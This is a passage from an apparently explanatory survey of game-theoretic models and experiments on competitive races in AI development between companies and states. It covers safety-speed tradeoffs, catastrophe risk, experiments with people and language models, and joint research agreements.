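Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave an early general account of what makes AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. They identified five factors, four of which correspond to numbers in the basic table:

- High trust means that each company is confident the other will hold back.
- Shared upside is a high value for mutual restraint (the 3).
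- Low exposure means that a company loses little by holding back alone (the 0).
- Low advantage means that a company gains little by racing alone (the 5).
- Shared downside is a bad result for both if both race (the 1).

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that trust can weaken cooperation in some games, such as chicken, where a company that is sure its rival will give way has more reason to race. They also expect one company's show of trust to encourage further trust.

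Events in 2026 partly tested that prediction. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace development. The September calls for restraint began with Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

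The quick response fits the prediction, but an endorsement is weak evidence of trust because a company gives up so little by making one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company wants its rivals to hold back, so even one that planned to keep racing would have reason to endorse restraint. Slowing down before rivals had given any guarantee would be much better evidence. Greater fear could also explain the agreement, since Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. In that case, the shared downside would have increased, and trust might not have changed.

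The call for restraint had less success abroad. China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. American companies may now trust one another more, but that gives them little reason to slow down if they still expect Chinese developers to race.

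## How competition sets the speed of development when all share the risk

Describing developers as either racing or holding back is a simplification, because they also decide how fast to race and how much care to take. Formal models of these decisions for AI go back to 2013.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

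A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth se, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now bears an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en).

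Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. It increases with µ, because a higher µ means that teams differ more in skill, so skimping on safety is less likely to change who wins.

Which teams take risks depends on what they know about each other's capability. With two teams and e = 1, a team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability, up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones. If everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because it could lose to the runner-up if it were more cautious.

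With µ = 3, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 15% | 50% | 17% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% | 33% |

More information raises the risk in every column, although public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but if teams know only their own capability, enmity is 0.5 and µ is 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

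In the model, the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. A tiny cut in safety can therefore decide a close race, which makes such cuts more tempting than they would be if research were unpredictable.

### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the same contest, with two states as the players. A higher score now makes a state more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. This advantage grows with m, the "decisiveness" of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50.

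More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a state's odds of winning more. Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the danger. States compete less if they find they are far apart in capability, but drastically reduce safety if they find they are close.

In the paper's simulations, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6. Above that, secrecy is safer, as Armstrong and colleagues found for high enmity. This is because luck affects the two cases differently. When capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from closely matched states, which restore safety quickly once a small lead matters less. Under secrecy, it comes mostly from states that know they are weak, and they respond less to a change in decisiveness.

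The Cold War missile race is an example of dangerous secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built long-range missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race might not have happened if the Soviet leaders had backed up their claims, because a state that knows it is far behind tends to give up.

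Their example of dangerous openness is the launch of Sputnik that same year. The launch showed the United States that it was only slightly behind. The American government had not been treating its own satellite as urgent, but launched one four months later. Both cases illustrate the model but do not test it. They show states speeding up, but give little evidence of whether the states also became more careless.

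In the basic model, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. This is closer to AI, where several companies run powerful models at once. In such a race, each state's caution partly protects its rival, so safety becomes a public good and both states free-ride by providing less of it. This makes the race more dangerous whatever the states know about each other.

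A state that is behind doesn't always use a risky technology. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, one that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses it only if it catches up with the leader.

Emery-Xu and colleagues advise being open early on, when progress is uncertain, and more secretive near the end, when a small lead is likely to decide the race. This is hard to follow because developers may disagree about how close the end is. The calculation also leaves out a drawback of secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach.

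### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Teams in these models decide once and can't react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh instead let two firms choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g below 1.

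Disaster can't strike while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. A hazard function gives the rate of disaster at each distance above the threshold. A hazard of 0.02 a month, for example, means about a 2% chance of disaster in the next month. The hazard may jump as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, and it never falls as the distance grows. A pause doesn't end the danger immediately, because the existing model stays above the threshold until safety catches up.

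A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and falls at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if their capabilities rise together. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

The results are easiest to see when the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. Firms that race together raise their profits at the rate α − β, while firms that "pace", keeping level with the threshold, raise them at g(α − β). Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to profit growth. If the hazard is lower than this difference, the extra profit is worth the risk, and the firms can't sustain pacing.

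A firm whose rival races regardless faces a different comparison. By racing too, it adds (1 − g)α to the growth of its own profit. If the hazard is higher than that, it does better to slow down even though its rival won't, so mutual racing is not an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both possible. With α = 2 and β = 1, the regions look like this:

| Speed of safety progress, g | Only racing if the hazard is below | Only pacing if the hazard is above | Result for a hazard of 0.3 |
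|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Only racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Both possible |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Only pacing |

The middle region is a stag hunt played over time. In one numerical example, a leader earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profit if it waits for a rival who never stops racing, and 0.345 if it races immediately.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader slows down and lets it. The leader gives up its whole lead in return for safety, but only if the safety threshold isn't too far below its current position. If the threshold is too far below, waiting sacrifices too much growth and still leaves the leader exposed to the danger, so it keeps racing. An industry whose firms start to worry late may therefore have lost the chance to pace.

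Faster safety progress favours pacing because the firms give up less growth by keeping level with the threshold, but it may not rule out racing. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, since the firms take longer to get far above it. With the same profit rates and a discount rate of 3, the formulas imply that racing remains an equilibrium for every g below 1 if the hazard rises by 4 or less per unit of distance. If the hazard is instead constant above the threshold, both cutoffs shrink towards zero as g approaches 1, and racing eventually stops being an equilibrium.

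The effect of safety research on the race thus depends on whether the danger from AI starts suddenly or builds up gradually, which nobody knows. The model also assumes that safety progresses at the same speed whatever the firms do. If safety researchers need more capable models to study, as some defenders of racing argue, pausing would slow their work too. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to everyone else. They can also see each other's progress, and pacing is harder when progress is hidden.

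### Separating the prize from the shared risk

Developers have two reasons to go faster than they would if they acted together. Each wants to win the prize, and each ignores the danger it creates for the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each reason contributes.

The model follows three laboratories through a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory puts a fixed share of its computing power into making its AI more capable, 5% into safety, and the rest into serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers the danger at every later stage, so a slower laboratory has more safety knowledge when it reaches each stage.

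Three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, such as market leadership, and finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Each laboratory also has a business that it keeps regardless of who wins, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys everything for all three.

Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a laboratory accepted it. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for all three laboratories, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to offset receiving everything a month later. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 points offset the wait, another 0.5 arise because the laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 7.5 offset its lower chance of winning the prize.

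These are the results when each reason for racing is present or absent:

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize for speed, but each laboratory counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and each laboratory counts a third of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
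| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A share of 0.06% still allows some development because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months, the laboratories have nearly 3,000 times as much as they started with.

How much of the added risk is due to the prize depends on which of the two reasons Gan removes first. Removing the prize first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If the laboratories are first made to count all the danger they create, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize then accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two reasons multiply each other, so a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger acts as though the prize were three times as tempting.

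One laboratory can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If it adopts the common rule's share of 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

More spending on safety also reduces the risk less than it could, because the laboratories respond by racing harder. If all three raise their safety share from 5% to 25%, they also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. The same safety share under a common rule would reduce it to 4.1%. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed.

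Much of this rests on assumed numbers. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, and sets the value of a head start so that the model produces that figure. The 18 months is therefore an input to the model, while the 69 months is a result. Gan also assumes that the prize makes up half of what the laboratories stand to gain.

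Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, with a takeoff of about four years. The prize accounts for 69% of the improvement if Gan removes it before the danger that laboratories impose on one another, and 20% if Gan removes it after. The average is 44%, so on average the danger now matters more than the prize.

Below about 12%, the model violates its own assumption, because the laboratories would put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize for speed. This is a serious limitation, since AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10% in surveys that Gan cites. But those researchers weren't asked to assume a fast takeoff with little safety work, so their estimates should be lower than the figure that belongs in the model.

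The common rule also doesn't necessarily set the best pace for society. It maximises what the laboratories own at the end, and leaves out the benefits to people of having advanced AI sooner and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. A government that refused to delay AI by more than a year could still lower the risk, but only from 75% to 47%.

### Why full publication would slow the race

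In Gan's model, the three laboratories would choose the coordinated pace without any rule if they all published every capabilities finding immediately. They would then work from one shared frontier and finish on the same date, so research wouldn't improve any laboratory's chance at the prize.

Publication would also make each laboratory count the full danger of its work. With separate frontiers, a laboratory that does extra research gets all the benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the extra danger. On a shared frontier, its research brings everyone's arrival forward, but its own arrival moves by only a third as much. The benefit and the danger shrink by the same proportion, so the laboratory balances them as a common rule would.

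This seems to contradict Bostrom's worry that openness makes a race more dangerous by keeping developers close together, but Bostrom had partial openness in mind. When developers are close but can still pull ahead, a small lead is worth competing for, and that incentive disappears if no one can ever pull ahead.

In practice, openness falls short of this ideal because developers publish late, keep some research private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. Even a short delay restores part of the incentive. Under Gan's formula, a laboratory that publishes its findings three months late could improve its odds against each rival by up to 25%. Open-weight releases are even further from the ideal because the weights don't show how the developer made the model.

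The result also leaves out free-riding on research. In the model, a laboratory loses no sales by contributing to the shared frontier. If research cost money, full publication could make development too slow instead of too fast, and the laboratories would need a way to share the cost.

### Whether more competitors make the race more dangerous

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) asks whether it is better to have few firms or many. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

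The paper also identifies a critical number of firms above which the expected value of building AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate" and hope to win.

Suppose a firm would gain 10 from building AGI safely and lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% whoever builds it. Building AGI has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 for the firm. If the firm drops out and a rival builds AGI instead, its expected value is −20. It therefore stays in the race, though it would rather nobody built AGI. This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it.

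Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also lower the risk, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number of firms it raises the risk. Limits on computing power might therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few developers.

One of the three economists, Polborn (2025), had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of the number of players. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* assumes that each player decides how much freedom to give its AI. More freedom makes the AI more useful in competition, but past some unknown point it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the least careful player.

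All players therefore choose the same level of caution, even if they value winning differently. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one falls behind without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions too. The player that most wants to win determines how cautious an equilibrium can be.

Players in this model become more careful as their number grows, because a small increase in one player's recklessness is less likely to change who wins. With n players, the effect of such an increase is proportional to (n − 1)/n², the same expression that gives each firm's spending in a patent contest, and it falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five. By Polborn's formula, the danger is greatest with two players if the most eager player values winning less than it fears the catastrophe. If it values winning more, adding a third player increases the danger.

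The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what an additional competitor adds:

| Model | Effect of more competitors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually more dangerous | A rival is more likely to be close behind |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More dangerous | More of the industry's resources go to speed |
| Gan | More dangerous | Each laboratory counts less of the danger and has more rivals to beat |
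| Polborn | Usually safer beyond two | Extra recklessness is less likely to change the winner |

In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. This assumes that splitting the industry among more laboratories doesn't add danger. If each new laboratory brings its own danger, the total risk still rises, though each laboratory may race less hard.

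The assumption that only the least careful developer matters seems too strong for AI, because an accident could happen at any of the laboratories training powerful systems. This supports the view that more frontier developers mean more risk. But a merger wouldn't necessarily help if it left two large, evenly matched developers, and Polborn's result is a reason not to assume that a race between the United States and China is safe just because it has only two competitors.

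### Where the models agree and where they conflict

All these models can produce a race that is faster or less careful than the competitors would choose together. In most of them, the danger also grows when a small lead matters more. Reducing the value of arriving first could therefore slow a race without anyone having to enforce a limit on its speed. In Gan's example, halving the value of a head start would lengthen the takeoff from 18 to 29 months and cut the risk from 75% to 49%.

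Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Tan about whether danger slows a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard makes firms hold back even against a rival that won't. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, models the race to AGI as a contest to move first and finds that the risk of shared ruin doesn't slow it. As in Conitzer's example of the flammable house, a disaster that would happen either way doesn't affect the choice. Whether danger slows a race therefore depends on whether one party's restraint makes a disaster less likely. A leader's restraint does so in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because only the most advanced system is dangerous and a slower leader delays the danger. Restraint helps much less if an equally advanced rival goes ahead regardless.

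Researchers also disagree about how rivals react when one party slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors slow down too if the commitment is credible, according to UChicago Harris. In Gan's model, rivals slow only partway in response to a large slowdown, and their response to a small one depends on the size of the prize. With three laboratories, the other two slow down if the prize is worth more than three times each laboratory's existing business, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's example sets the prize at exactly three times that value, so a small slowdown by one laboratory has no effect on the others.

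## How people and AI models behave in experimental races

Most race models assume that competitors work out the best response to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually respond. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished the experiment. The players were about 28 years old on average, and 44% came from South Africa. Each played a company racing against one other participant.

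### The rules of the race

In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then see what the other chose. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Players also earn points each round, shown here with the player's own result first:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

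The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who has taken more steps then wins a prize of 100 points, worth £2. If the players tie, each gets 50 points.

Choosing Unsafe earns a player more points and progress in any single round, but it also raises the player's risk of a setback. That risk equals the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything that player earned in the race but takes nothing from the rival.

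Suppose the maximum risk is 60%, both players have chosen Safe for four rounds, and the race ends after the fifth. If both choose Safe again, they tie and get 55 points each. If only one chooses Unsafe, that player wins by half a step and would collect 106.4 points, but one Unsafe choice in five rounds carries a 12% chance of losing everything, so the average payoff is 93.6 points. The Safe player gets 4.6. If both choose Unsafe, they tie, and each has an 88% chance of keeping 56 points, for an average of 49.3.

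A single late Unsafe choice therefore raises a player's expected score whatever the rival does, but choosing Unsafe for the whole race can lower it. Over nine rounds against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who always chooses Unsafe would collect 121.6 points but has a 60% chance of losing them. The player's expected score is therefore 48.6, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe. If players had to pick one option for the whole race, the 60% and 90% versions would be stag hunts. In the 10% version, both players would do slightly better by always choosing Unsafe.

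### What people did

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. The small difference between the 10% version and the other two is statistically significant, but the researchers added the 10% version after seeing how people played the other two. Players' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand by asking them to choose between gambles, didn't predict their choices either.

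The rival's last move mattered more. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would choose it about 70% of the time after a rival's Unsafe move. In a fuller analysis, the odds were 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move if the player had just chosen Safe and the race was roughly level.

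Both estimates are statistically clear, but the researchers ran the analyses behind them after their predictions had failed. In the analysis they had planned in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.057). That analysis allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, so it attributes some of the similarity between two players to the pair rather than to the last move.

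The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is even less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players were instead slightly more likely to choose it again the further ahead they were. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more later, though this isn't statistically clear in the fullest analysis.

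None of these estimates proves that one move caused the next, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. Pairing people with a computer-controlled rival that chose at random would test this better. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure. That may be good advice, but their experiment can't show how much less often people would choose Unsafe under weaker competition, because everyone in it had a rival and the same prize to win.

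### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reported what happened when seven language models played the two-player race against copies of themselves. The models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe over the first five rounds:

| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
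| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

Some models almost always made the same choice at a given level of risk. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never did when it was 90%. Two of the Gemini models chose Unsafe every time at 10%. People's choices, by contrast, barely changed with the risk.

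GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but played differently. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next choice from five facts about the race. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight in predicting people's choices, but 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to people at 51%, although it chose Unsafe much less often than they did.

People also varied more among themselves. When the researchers sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 race they sorted fell into one of two. Some of this contrast is expected, because running one model 60 times is more like testing one person 60 times than testing 60 people. Instructions also affected how models played. When the researchers told models to act as an executive with a given attitude to risk, the models played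 Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often under the boldest description than under the most cautious one.

Two of the models also raced in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. These results don't show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because neither model had a steady trend and the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%), which fits the falling-behind account, but GPT-5.4-nano played much the same in any position.

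A model can make a valid choice without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Retelling the same game as a different story moved its share of Unsafe choices from zero to as much as a third. The seven other models may understand the game better, but they weren't given the same test.

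*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, points out that models can play thousands of games, far more than researchers could feasibly run with people. This would be useful for studying races if researchers first established where models do and don't imitate human strategy. In this race, most of the models were poor substitutes for people.

### Strategies that spread by imitation

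Han had already studied a similar race with other co-authors, using evolutionary game theory. Each player in these models follows a simple strategy rather than calculating what to do. Players compare their earnings with another player's and are more likely to copy that player's strategy the more it earns, so strategies that earn more spread.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares players who are always Safe with players who are always Unsafe. The race ends when someone completes a fixed number of steps, and Unsafe players move s times as fast. The prize is so large that earnings along the way hardly matter. If p is the risk of a setback, two Unsafe players racing each other earn s(1 − p) times as much per round as two Safe players. Players are therefore better off all being Safe than all being Unsafe if p is above 1 − 1/s.

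That isn't enough for Safe to spread, because Unsafe players also beat every Safe player they meet, and a win is worth twice as much as a tie. In a population split evenly between the two, Unsafe players earn 3s(1 − p) times as much as Safe players. Safe does better only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, as in the experiment, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%:

| Risk of a setback | Better for everyone | Strategy that spreads |
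|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Regulation is needed only in the middle range of risk. In a very long race, where earnings along the way matter more than the prize, Safe strategies can spread at lower levels of risk.

The experiment's three risk levels fall into the three ranges, so the theory suggests mostly Unsafe play at 10% and 60% and mostly Safe play at 90%. People didn't switch from mostly Unsafe to mostly Safe play in this way. The experiment's rules differ slightly from the theory's, but a model built on the experiment's rules predicts an even sharper change, from 98% Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60% to 2% at 90%.

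Fernández Domingos and Han's model fit the data better when they made imitation much less reliable. In the version with reliable imitation, a player almost always copies someone who earns 5 points more. In the version that fits best, a player copies someone who earns 50 points more only 62% of the time. The researchers also chose the model's strategies after seeing how people had played, so the fit is not an independent test of the theory.

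The experiment better supports strategies that respond to the rival. In the 2019 model, adding players who start Safe and then copy their rival's last move makes no difference in a short race. In the newer model, these players do best when the maximum risk is 90%. They stay half a step behind an Unsafe rival, so the rival wins the prize but also takes the whole risk of a setback.

### Punishing unsafe players and rewarding safe ones

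*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added players who are always Safe but also try to influence others. Some punish an Unsafe rival by slowing it down, which slows them down too. A company might do this by reporting a competitor for misconduct or refusing to work with it. Others reward a Safe player by speeding it up to their own disadvantage, for example by sharing knowledge or staff.

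In the middle range of risk, punishment generally reduces Unsafe play, even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. When the risk is below 33%, effective punishment does harm because it holds back fast development that is worth the risk. Rewards don't have this drawback, but they are less effective unless the recipient gains much more speed than the giver loses.

Rewards also invite free-riding, because a Safe player who accepts rewards but gives none always does better than one who gives them. Rewarders therefore remain rare, but they can still help by displacing some Unsafe players before they are displaced by other Safe players. The paper recommends rewards when nobody yet knows how large the risk is, and punishment when the risk is clearly high.

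The experiment didn't test either. Its players had only one way to answer an Unsafe rival, which was to choose Unsafe themselves.

### Lessons from role-playing exercises

Role-playing exercises give players more options, including agreements. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet and Tencent as they develop increasingly powerful AI. Teams choose their actions without knowing the others' choices, and can keep some actions secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes, sometimes by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024.

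The teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then asked each team in private whether it would comply, and usually at least one chose to defect. In almost every game, the facilitator also let a team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI delay for safety, and no team did. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

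Both kinds of free-riding appeared in the games. Teams often stole model weights or research secrets, and some companies tried to get governments to share the cost of safety work. Outcomes tended to be better when states coordinated or paused before reaching the most advanced AI. The facilitators came to think that a successful agreement must guarantee each state's autonomy, because otherwise the side that is behind may see its rival's success as a threat to its survival.

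These lessons are impressions more than measurements. The three facilitators had helped to design the game, and they completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. They rarely say how many games followed a given pattern. The rules also encourage conflict because teams have their own victory conditions. A private question about whether to defect may also give players the idea.

The players weren't typical either. Most were young, educated people from Europe and North America, and many worked in AI or were training to. They were less comfortable playing Chinese officials than Western ones, so the games are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do. Many players already knew about the risks of advanced AI, which makes the teams' refusal to delay more surprising. But deploying a dangerous system in a game harms nobody, so real leaders might be more cautious.

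### From players to governments and firms

The race experiment shows that copying a rival's risky choices is a plausible danger, but not how often large companies would do it. Its players were individuals competing for £2 who couldn't talk to each other or make promises. Companies can sign contracts, and they have boards, lawyers and regulators. Larger stakes might also make them more careful, or more determined to win.

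A bigger difference is that a setback in the experiment hurts only the player who took the risk. Choosing Safe doesn't protect the rival, so nobody can free-ride on the other player's restraint. The experiment therefore tests whether people cut corners to win, but not whether they slow down when part of the benefit goes to others.

Players saw their rival's choice at the end of every round, and they still chose Unsafe more than half the time. This kind of transparency may help enforce an agreement, but without one it may simply let each side see when to start cutting corners on safety.

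There is least evidence about cooperation itself. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that existing models of AI development mostly assume an arms race or winner-takes-all competition. It asks how companies would behave if they shared safety tests or divided the profits. An experiment could study this by letting players split the prize in advance or pay jointly to lower the risk.

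## Joint research and joint restraint among firms

Unlike the players in these experiments, who couldn't make promises, companies can sign contracts. Two AI companies could agree to fund research jointly or to slow down together, so that neither free-rides on the other's results or restraint. Economists worked out much of the theory of joint research in the 1980s, soon after the United States relaxed its competition law to allow more of it.

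### When deciding together leads to more research

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, model two firms that sell the same product. Each firm first chooses how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers the firm's own cost per unit, and a fraction of that saving, β, spills over to its rival. If β is 0.2, research that cuts one firm's cost by 10 also cuts the other's by 2.

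A firm that does research x while its rival does y has a unit cost of A − x − βy, where A is the cost without any research. The price is a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total output. Research costs γx²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last. In equilibrium, the firm produces [(a − A) + (2 − β)x + (2β − 1)y]/3b.

The main result is in the last term of that formula. A rival's research lowers the firm's own costs but also makes the rival a stronger competitor. These effects cancel out when β is one half. The firm gains from its rival's research when β is higher and loses when it is lower.

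Firms that decide separately ignore what their research does to each other, while firms that decide together take it into account. In both cases they still compete for customers afterwards. Each firm's research is then:

- deciding separately: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- deciding together: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The second amount is larger whenever β is above one half. With b = 1, γ = 2 and a − A = 1, the formulas give these results:

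| Spillover, β | How the firms decide | Research per firm | Total output | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Separately | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.123 |
| 0.2 | Together | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.132 |
| 0.8 | Separately | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.162 |
| 0.8 | Together | 0.31 | 1.04 | 0.174 |

Deciding together raises the firms' profits in both cases, but customers benefit only when spillovers are large. At β = 0.2, the firms earn 7% more by doing 40% less research and selling about a tenth less. In all four cases they do less research than would be best for society. In Loury's patent race, firms did too much research, but this model has no prize for finishing first, and customers keep part of the research's value.

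Each firm also has a reason to break the agreement. At β = 0.8, suppose one firm does the 0.31 of research it promised and its partner does only 0.19, the amount most profitable for the partner. The partner's profit rises from 0.174 to 0.187. The firm that kept its promise earns 0.148, less than the 0.162 it would have earned with no agreement. Joint research therefore needs a contract that fixes what each partner contributes.

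### Safety findings and secret methods

In an erratum to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) discuss what makes the spillover rate β high or low. General, early-stage research spills over more than work on a particular product, and partners learn more from each other than from outsiders.

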